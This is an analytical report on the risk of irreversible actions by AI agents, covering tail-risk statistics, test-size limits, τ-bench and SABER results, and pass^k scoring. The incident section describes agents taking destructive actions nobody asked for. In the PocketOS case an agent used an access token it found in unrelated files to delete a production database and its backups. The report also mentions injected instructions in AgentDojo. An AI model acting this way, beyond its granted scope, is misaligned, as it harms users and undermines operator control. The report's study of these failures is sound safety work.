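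P(success) = 0.999^95 × 0.99^5 ≈ 0.909 × 0.951 ≈ 86%

On average, a run has 0.095 lasting errors from its reversible steps and 0.05 from its five irreversible ones. The irreversible steps therefore account for about a third of the lasting errors, though they make up only a twentieth of the run.

| Reversible errors repaired | Runs that succeed | Runs with an irreversible error | Share of lasting errors from the five steps |
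|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 50% | 59% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 90% | 86% | 4.9% | 34% |
| 99% | 94% | 4.9% | 84% |
| All | 95% | 4.9% | 100% |

Better repair raises the success rate, but about one run in 20 still contains an irreversible error. (This assumes that the agent reaches all five steps in every run.)

The 4.9% figure is too low if earlier mistakes cause errors in the irreversible steps. Suppose each payment depends on ten lookups, and the agent repairs 90% of its lookup errors before paying. The unrepaired errors raise the chance that a payment is wrong from 1% to 2%. The overall success rate is still 86%, but 9.5% of runs now contain an irreversible error.

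### Why retries matter

An error at a reversible step mostly just delays the agent, because it can try again. If the agent always notices its errors and its attempts are independent, the chance of three wrong attempts in a row is one in a million. The extra work also averages out over many runs. In 1,000 runs, the reversible steps would need about 960 retries, and rarely over 60 more or fewer than that.

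An agent gets only one attempt at an irreversible step. Two runs can start from the same state and differ only by chance in one decision, so that one run pays the customer and the other pays a stranger. If the payment could be undone, a retry would remove that difference.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts irreversible agent actions with a chatbot's wrong answers, which a user can read and discard before anything outside the conversation changes. An early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later, so it can contribute to much of the harm that follows.

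### Failure rate and loss

Two agents can have very different failure rates and still lose the same amount on average:

- Agent A loses $100 in 10% of its runs.
- Agent B loses $100,000 in 0.01% of its runs, or one in 10,000.

Both agents lose $10 per run on average. The standard case would produce losses at agent B's rate if one in 500 of its irreversible errors cost $100,000.

In a test of 1,000 runs, agent A would have about 100 losses, and its measured average would be close to $10 per run. Agent B would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of no losses, which would make its measured average $0. In the other 10% of tests, B would have at least one loss and a measured average of $100 per run or more, so no test of this length can give its true average.

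The standard deviation of the loss is $30 per run for agent A and $1,000 for agent B. Measuring the average loss with a standard error of $1 would take 900 runs of A and a million runs of B.

Scoring severity on a short scale can hide the problem too. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. If agent A's losses count as low severity and agent B's as high, A has a risk of 0.025 and B a risk of 0.0001. B would look 250 times safer even though both lose the same amount of money, because the scale treats a high-severity loss as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. Other industries set explicit limits on severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

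### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Finance has two common measures of tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the loss does not exceed at least 95% of the time. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Level | Value at risk, A | Value at risk, B | Expected shortfall, A | Expected shortfall, B |
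|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $100 | $0 | $100 | $200 |
| 99% | $100 | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $0 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $0 | $100 | $100,000 |

Value at risk makes agent B look harmless at every level in the table, because B loses nothing in 99.99% of its runs. Expected shortfall includes the rare loss. At the 99% level, the worst 1% of runs contains all of B's losses, so the average loss in those runs is $10 / 0.01, or $1,000.

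Another defect of value at risk is that the figure for several risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate figures. One run of agent B has a 95% value at risk of zero, but 1,000 independent runs together have one of $100,000, because the chance of at least one loss is 9.5%. Expected shortfall for combined risks never exceeds the sum of the separate figures. For the same 1,000 runs, it is about $110,000, well below the $200,000 that comes from adding up the single runs.

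This affects proposals for controlling agents, such as *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), which suggests charging each action against a shared budget before it takes effect. The charge is a high quantile of the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery, a measure known as value at risk. With a 95% quantile, the charge for each run of agent B would be zero. Mohammadi chose value at risk because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, but notes that the budget could use expected shortfall instead.

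*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) also sets a shared budget, here across the steps of one agent's workflow, but measures risk with a weighted average that gives bad outcomes more weight. Expected shortfall is a special case that weights the worst outcomes equally and ignores the rest.

Both approaches still need data about the tail. If agent B's expected shortfall were estimated from a 1,000-run test, the estimate would be zero nine times in ten.

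### What a clean test can show

If each run has a chance h of a severe loss and runs are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N runs is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − h)^N

Agent B's chance of causing at least one large loss is 9.5% over 1,000 runs, 63% over 10,000 and 95% over 30,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

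The same formula gives the number of test runs needed. If the true rate is h, the probability of seeing no severe losses in n runs is (1 − h)^n, which falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/h. This gives the "rule of three": after n runs without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. To show that severe losses happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. After only 1,000 clean runs, the tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 30 times agent B's actual rate.

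An agent's loss rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At exactly one loss in 10,000 runs, it would pass a 30,000-run test only 5% of the time. To pass half the time, it would need a rate of about one loss in 43,000 runs.

Medicine has used the rule for decades, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to tests of agents. For example, a test that checks only the final answer can miss a private document sent to the wrong address.

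The worse a mistake would be, the more testing is needed to rule it out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator would need 915 clean tests if an unsafe model caused harm in one test in 100, and 92,097 if it did so in one in 10,000. The second figure is about three times what the rule of three gives, partly because the standard of evidence is stricter. Another reason may be that the safe model used for comparison is not harmless. The figures would fit one that causes harm half as often as the unsafe model, which is harder to tell apart from it than a harmless model would be.

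All these counts apply only if the test runs resemble real use. Repeating 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 runs, but little evidence about a customer request that isn't among the 100. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure testers haven't seen. It sets an upper limit on that chance and updates the limit after each output.

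### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated the probability that each prompt would lead to a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. They fitted a line to the ten highest values, after a transformation, and used it to extrapolate from 100–1,000 prompts to 10,000–90,000.

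The main test used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments took the probability of a particular output directly from the model instead of sampling thousands of answers. This is much harder to do for a 100-step run, because the outcome also depends on what tools and people send back.

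Another approach splits a rare event into stages. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, an engineering method that treats a one-in-10,000 event as four stages, each with a 10% chance given the one before. By the paper's rule of thumb, a direct estimate would take about a million samples, while subset simulation with 1,000 samples per stage takes about 4,000. But the method requires a score for how close each sample came to failure. A wrong payment may have no obvious near misses, since an agent can make no mistakes until it picks the wrong account.

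*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the difference. The method estimates the chance of failure for one fixed prompt at a time, so an operator would still need to know which prompts to examine.

### Losses that arrive together

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, but agents often share a model version, a set of instructions or a login. A new model version might misread the same kind of invoice in every run that uses it, and someone who steals a shared login can reach every account that accepts it.

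Suppose a company runs agent B 1,000 times a day. If the runs fail independently, a loss occurs on about one day in ten, and three or more losses occur on the same day about once in 6,500 days. If instead all 1,000 runs fail together on one day in 10,000, the average loss is still $10 per run, but the company loses $100 million on that day.

Testing also becomes harder. A month has 30,000 runs but only 30 independent days. There is a 99.7% chance that the month passes without a bad day, and if it does, the rule of three shows only that bad days probably make up less than 10% of all days.

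Mohammadi simulated a milder version with 50 purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 per order, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a day. When a price alert made all of them more likely to buy at once, every purchase passed its individual check, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit, mostly because there were twenty times as many agents under the same limit.

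A shared budget kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs, though by Mohammadi's method the failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%. The budget depended on accurate prices. When the shared trigger cut the average share of money recovered from 75% to 25%, the system exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while its own accounts showed no problem.

Stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well. Even with instant information, losses ended slightly above the limit, and with a delay they reached 2.2 times the limit, because the purchases had already gone through. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a general form of this result. If an irreversible act takes no time and monitoring doesn't change its probability, only prevention reduces the risk, for example by taking the action away from the agent or delaying when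 it takes effect. This conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, but they are realistic for an instant transfer or a sent message.

Mohammadi's strongest evidence that real agents act alike comes from attacks. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material agents read, one planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the affected runs on average. Mohammadi also found that agents given the same customer-service task tend to take the same external actions, but this is weaker evidence of shared errors because agents that do a task correctly will also act alike.

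### Gambler's ruin

Mathematicians have studied games with a state of no return since the 1650s, when Blaise Pascal posed a version of the problem to Pierre de Fermat. In its modern form, a gambler bets $1 per round against an opponent with unlimited money and stops only when the money is gone. If the chance p of winning a round is 50% or less, ruin is certain in the long run. If p is higher, a gambler who starts with k dollars has this chance of eventual ruin:

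P(ruin) = ((1 − p) / p)^k

A gambler who bets $1 a round, with a 51% chance of winning each one, goes broke 67% of the time when starting with $10, although every bet is favourable on average. Starting with $100 reduces that to less than 2%, because the gambler can survive a longer run of bad luck.

The same applies to a firm that runs agent A or agent B. Suppose it has $50,000 in reserve and earns $15 per run before losses, so either agent makes an average profit of $5 per run. With agent A, the firm has practically no chance of going bankrupt. With agent B, it has a 28% chance of a loss during the first 3,333 runs, which would bankrupt it.

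### The value of keeping options open

Irreversible choices have another drawback, which applies even when no one goes bankrupt. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses it for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. A planner can develop the land now or wait. Development is permanent, and by the second period the planner will know how much the land is worth developed and undeveloped.

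Suppose developed land will be worth $60 million in the second period. Wild land will be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability, so its average value is $50 million. Developing early earns an extra $10 million in the first period.

Waiting is better than developing now by $10 million, because a planner who waits can choose after learning the land's value. Half the time the best choice is worth $100 million, and half the time $60 million, for an average of $80 million. Developing now is worth a total of $70 million. A planner who considers only averages will still develop now, since waiting seems to be worth $60 million at best.

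Fisher defines the option value as the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes:

Option value = E[max(wild, developed)] − max(E[wild], E[developed])

Here the difference is $80 million minus $60 million, or $20 million. It can never be negative, and it requires the planner to learn something by waiting, but not to dislike risk. It doesn't always favour delay. If early development earned $30 million instead of $10 million, developing now would be better.

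Fisher argued that this option value is the same as the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investment. Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Fisher's measures the value of learning if the planner preserves the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of preserving it. In the example, Fisher's is $20 million and Dixit and Pindyck's is $10 million, because theirs accounts for what the planner could have gained by developing immediately.

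When an agent is about to send a payment, waiting has option value only if the agent might learn something new in the meantime, such as from a lookup showing that the account number is wrong. Otherwise, waiting just delays the payment.

### Time averages and ensemble averages

Ole Peters argues that averages over possible outcomes can mislead people who have to live through a sequence of them. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use a repeated coin toss in which heads increases a gambler's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 is 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a 10% loss over two rounds, or about 5% per round.

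After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 each would have about $13,000 on average, because a few would win enormous amounts. The typical gambler would have 52 cents, and only 14% would have made a profit.

The average over many gamblers is an ensemble average, and the average over one gambler's long run is a time average. Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic when the two are equal, which is not the case for wealth in the coin toss. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) therefore propose judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time instead of by expected utility. Expected utility, the standard economic approach, gives each outcome a subjective value and averages those values.

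Peters and Adamou accept the use of an ensemble average when many people actually pool their results. A large company that runs an agent 100,000 times comes close to pooling, as long as the losses are independent, but a customer whose savings depend on one of those runs does not.

Economists mainly object that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out that the theory ranks probability distributions and applies even to a choice that one person makes once. It uses the average to compare options, whether or not anyone receives that average.

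They also argue that choosing by growth rate can lead to absurd decisions. In their example, a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. One divides the money by 1,000 each round, leaving practically nothing. The other has a 1-in-10,000 chance each round of wiping out almost all the money, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. More than 99.9% of people who chose this second process would end up with $10 million. Yet if the wipe-out is extreme enough, choosing by growth rate means taking the certain loss.

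The example works because it lasts only three rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, 63% of people who chose the risky process would be wiped out, and over much longer periods almost everyone would be. Peters's criterion describes that long run, and Doctor and colleagues show that it can be a poor guide over such a short period.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that Peters's approach makes few testable predictions. For a standard investment problem, the approach gives the same answer as expected utility only when utility is the logarithm of wealth, and Toda finds no answer in it for someone who must also decide how much to spend each year. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Peters and Adamou extend the match with expected utility to other utility functions and propose testing the prediction that people's apparent attitude to risk changes when the way their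 wealth grows changes. They cite experiments that support this prediction, although Doctor and colleagues had criticised the design of an earlier one. Bouchaud and Farmer, in *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, accept part of Peters's critique and reject part of it.

Under logarithmic utility, where the two theories can agree, the choice between agents A and B depends heavily on the wealth of the firm that bears the loss. One run of agent B is only 0.5% worse than one run of agent A for a firm worth $10 million, but about seven times worse for a firm worth $100,100.

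## Evidence on state-changing actions and real incidents

The standard case assumes that a few steps account for most of the risk. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in the logs of customer-service agents. They found that success depended far more on actions that changed something than on actions that only read information. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, though, because part of it comes from how the test grades runs.

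### State-changing steps on τ-bench

The runs came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline (50 tasks) or an online shop (115 tasks). The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up and change records.

Cuadron and colleagues separated state-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from those that only gather information. State-changing actions made up 14–18% of steps.

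The paper compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task and defines the "decisive deviation" as the first extra action at which the failed run departs from the successful one. Taken literally, this definition can pick out the wrong step. If an agent makes a harmless extra lookup at step 3 and cancels the wrong booking at step 20, step 3 counts as the decisive deviation.

The regression uses a simpler measure, the difference between the number of actions in a run and the number in the reference solution. The researchers calculated this difference separately for state-changing actions and other actions, then estimated how the odds of success changed with each additional unit of difference.

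For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each deviation in state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 96%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4. A 96% cut would lower those odds to 0.16, which is a probability of 0.16 / 1.16, or about 14%.

| Model and domain | Cut in odds per state-changing deviation | An 80% chance becomes | Cut in odds per other deviation | An 80% chance becomes |
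|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 14% | 19% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 26% | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 34% | 4% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 24% | 9% | 78% |
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 58% | 1% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 64% | 2% | 80% |

All six effects for state-changing actions are statistically significant, compared with three of the six for other actions. The paper's abstract gives the maximum cuts as 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but its results table gives 96% for airline and 92% for retail. The table is probably right, because its retail rows contain 345 or 690 runs, both multiples of the 115 retail tasks.

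### Does the regression show cause?

τ-bench grades a run mainly by comparing the database at the end with the one that the reference solution produces. An unwanted cancellation changes the database and so fails the run, whereas an unnecessary lookup changes nothing. Much of the contrast in the table therefore follows from the grading.

Counting actions also misses some errors and assigns others to the wrong type of action. An agent that cancels the wrong booking makes as many changes as one that cancels the right booking, so its deviation is zero. If an agent misreads a lookup and so never issues a refund, the deviation appears under state-changing actions, although the mistake was in the reading.

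Extra lookups can also be associated with failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, five extra lookups are associated with 65% lower odds of success, the same reduction as for one state-changing deviation by GPT-5 on retail tasks. The lookups may not cause the failures, since an agent that has already made a mistake may search more.

The regression does support the narrower conclusion that an error, whatever its cause, usually starts to affect the customer at a state-changing action, so that is a sensible place to check.

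### Errors in the benchmark

Some of τ-bench's reference solutions were wrong. Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks. In one retail task, the reference solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In one airline task, the reference solution issued a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. Several other solutions cancelled reservations before the customer had agreed.

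Other corrections accept more than one right answer, such as the same two cancellations in either order. The instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks also lacked necessary detail. One customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one of them. By the paper's estimate, these faults limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

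Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of the airline set supports the audit. The cleaned set keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks and excludes the rest for similar reasons, including answer keys that contradict the policy.

The regression used the original tasks, so the faults affect it too. If a reference solution wrongly cancels a booking, an agent that correctly leaves the booking alone is marked as having a state-changing deviation and failing the task. Such cases make deviations look more harmful than they are.

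### A check before each change

The paper's safeguard, also named SABER, adds a second model that monitors the agent's proposed actions. Lookups go ahead as usual. Before a state-changing action, the second model restates the relevant rules for the agent, describes the action in plain language and prompts the customer to confirm it. It also keeps the context short by summarising earlier parts of the conversation and retrieving only those relevant to the current request.

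In the paper's example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. An unguarded agent cancels the flight instead. With the safeguard, the agent first asks about cancelling, and the customer decides to keep the booking.

The table gives success rates without and with the safeguard, averaged over three runs of each task. "Corrected" means the revised version of τ-bench.

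| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% → 63.3% | 58.5% → 78.2% | 64.3% → 71.6% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 62.6% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 56.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen3-Thinking gained the most. With only 150 airline runs in each condition, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly five percentage points. Some of the smaller gains and both of the small falls could therefore be due to chance. Correcting the tasks raised GPT-5's airline score without the safeguard by 34 points, about twice the gain from the safeguard on the original tasks.

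These results are better evidence of cause than the regression, because the researchers changed how the agent worked and measured the outcome. But they changed several things at once. All the versions compared here included context cleaning. For Qwen3-Thinking on corrected airline tasks, adding only the reminders gave 68.0%, adding only confirmation gave 68.7%, and adding both gave 78.7%. On retail tasks, adding either one gave nearly 81%, and adding both gave 77.7%. The choice of second model also mattered, since the airline gain was about 10 points instead of 20 when Qwen3-Thinking checked its own actions.

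On SWE-bench, which has no customer to ask, the researchers could use only the reminders. Qwen3-Thinking's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

More generally, a check can interrupt runs that were going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a model that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. Letting it intervene cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected another's. The paper recommends a small pilot before deployment.

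The simulated customer is also more attentive than many real users. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption can't undo a payment that has already gone out.

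In the standard case, 4.9% of runs contain an irreversible error. If users checked all five irreversible steps and caught 80% of the errors, that would fall to 1.0%. If they approved everything automatically in 40% of runs and still caught 80% of the errors in the rest, it would be about 2.6%. Confirming only the irreversible steps takes five questions per run, while confirming every state-changing step would take about 16 if such steps were as frequent as in τ-bench.

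### How common are irreversible actions?

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, or about 8,000 calls, is still the best available figure. If agents got 1% of those wrong, the sample would contain about 80 irreversible errors.

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications of the calls against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' data. Because the category is so rare, even a low error rate could distort the estimate. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.5% of reversible calls, more than half of the 0.8% would be false alarms. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

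Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. A coding agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes one call to send a letter. The irreversible share in a typical run could therefore be well above 0.8%. Anthropic could not tell whether an action was real. Some of the financial trades may have been simulated, and the company believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

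About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. These figures are probably overestimates, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. On highly complex tasks, 67% of calls appeared to involve a human, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

### PocketOS, April 2026

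PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, and news reports add some details:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a "credential mismatch", according to Crane's post as quoted by PC Gamer.
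2. It searched files unrelated to the task and found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, as Botcrawl reports.
3. It used the token to delete a storage volume with a single call to Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. The volume held both the production database and its recent backups. All of it was gone in nine seconds.

The third step was the irreversible one because of how the token and the backups had been set up earlier. The token gave more access than PocketOS had realised, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, and the backups were on the volume they were meant to protect.

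The outage lasted 30 hours. Crane first wrote that "Reservations made in the last three months are gone", but *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company recovered its data two days later. PC Gamer credits Railway's help. So PocketOS could not undo the deletion on its own, but its provider had the means to do so.

A single bad decision caused the damage, not a build-up of small errors. The agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting a volume. It later wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a model can produce a plausible reason after the event. Crane blamed the wider industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds protections.

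Accounts of the incident disagree on several points:

- **Data loss:** The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" as a result. Several news reports mention the recovery.
- **Access:** TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that the agent "was allowed" to work with production-level access. The Verge's version, in which the company didn't know what the token could do, suggests an oversight.
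- **The key:** Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, instead of a Railway token. Other reports, including those that quote Crane, name Railway.

### Two later deletions

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test database. Backups restored only part of the data, so some of the loss was permanent. Antipov also faults the developer for giving the agent unrestricted permissions.

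The deletion in this case resulted from an earlier mistake. The agent had assumed, without checking, that it was connected to a test database, where the same command might have been harmless. Unverified assumptions about the environment were the most common cause of decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' study of failed coding runs. A check just before the deletion would have helped only if it identified the database the agent was connected to.

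In the third case, from autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, the file-storage service. As at PocketOS, the agent took a destructive action the task didn't require, and a copy it couldn't reach made the action reversible.

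Blocking dangerous requests wouldn't have prevented any of these deletions, since the users had asked for ordinary work. An unrelated benchmark for coding agents, also named *SABER* (2026), tests for this kind of harm by checking the state of a project's files after the agent has worked on them. It concludes that agents must also plan safely and choose operations that need as few permissions as possible.

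### What incident reports can't show

Some reported incidents may not have involved AI. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the story in English. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 still had the raw footage, so the show could be edited again. Neither account has independent confirmation, but TV4's comes from a named executive.

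Other stories are impossible to check. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but its source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

Even accurate incident reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

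The selection of incidents is also uneven. A database deleted in nine seconds is more likely to make the news than a customer-service agent that sends $40 to the wrong account, which the company may never notice. Small errors that build up over a long run are also harder to describe than one disastrous command. The three deletions above each resulted from a single bad decision or assumption, but that doesn't show that accumulated errors are rarer or do less total damage.

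Estimating how often agents' irreversible actions go wrong would require a record of the actions they attempt and the outcomes. Anthropic's sample includes the actions but not their outcomes, and the company cannot reliably link its API customers' separate requests into complete runs.

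## Pass^k and what repeated trials show

Unlike incident reports, a test lets researchers count every run. If they also repeat a task several times from the same starting point, they can see whether an agent that failed once fails again.

### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can run tests on each attempt and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024) for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get every case right.

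For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. The two are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* quotes a τ-bench result as 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8, but the 25% is pass^8. Pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1, because more attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success.

In the standard case of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, 37% of runs contain no errors. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one clean run in eight is 97%, and the chance that all eight are clean is 0.03%, the same as the chance of completing one 800-step run without an error. If the agent repairs 90% of its reversible errors, 86% of runs succeed, but pass^8 (the chance that all eight succeed) is only 31%. The chance that none of the eight runs contains an irreversible error is 67%.

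### Estimating pass^k from a few trials

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues give this unbiased estimate:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the successes. The ratio is therefore the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. The estimate for pass@k subtracts the groups that contain only failures:

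pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With six successes in eight trials, pass^4 is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 ≈ 0.21. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power instead gives about 0.32.

Estimating pass^4 by raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives a result that is too high on average. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, its pass^4 is 0.32. Over many batches of eight trials, the unbiased estimate averages 0.32, but this shortcut averages 0.39, because lucky batches raise the fourth power more than unlucky ones lower it.

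A single batch of trials still gives a noisy estimate for one task. The unbiased estimate is 0.21 for six successes, 0.5 for seven and 1 for eight, so a difference of one success changes it greatly. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. The number of trials must also be at least k. When it equals k, the estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

Averaging the success rate over all tasks first and then raising it to a power is a bigger mistake, because it treats every task as equally hard. Rivet's *TaxBench*, a test of tax work, lists GPT-5.5 at 79.3% pass@1 and 31.3% pass^5 on tax knowledge. The fifth power of 79.3% is 31.4%. All nine pass^5 scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 match this calculation to within about 0.1 percentage points. If Rivet calculated them this way, they contain no information about consistency beyond the pass@1 scores.

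### Chance failures and fixed failures

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores:

| Agent | One attempt | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | practically 100% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If an agent's average success rate across tasks is p and its attempts at each task are independent, pass^k lies between p^k and p. It is higher when tasks vary more in difficulty. The same kind of variation can make METR's hazard rate appear to fall.

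When an agent fails the same tasks every time, an operator can find those tasks and give them to people. Retrying can help with chance failures, but only if someone can tell that the first attempt failed and only if the failure did no lasting harm.

Pass^k also measures repeated attempts at the same task, not attempts at different tasks. If eight customers each bring a randomly chosen task, each agent in the table has only a 17% chance of serving all eight correctly. A high pass^8 therefore doesn't mean that an agent will go a long time without failing when its tasks vary.

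### τ-bench in 2024

Each trial of a τ-bench task starts with the same database and gives the simulated customer the same instructions. In the original tests, GPT-4 played the customer at temperature 1, which allows a good deal of randomness in word choice. The agents ran at temperature 0, which removes most of it. Much of the variation between trials therefore came from how the customer phrased things.

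GPT-4o performed best of the 12 models tested. It succeeded in about 61% of single attempts on retail tasks and 35% on airline tasks, but its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. Newer agents have long scored higher.

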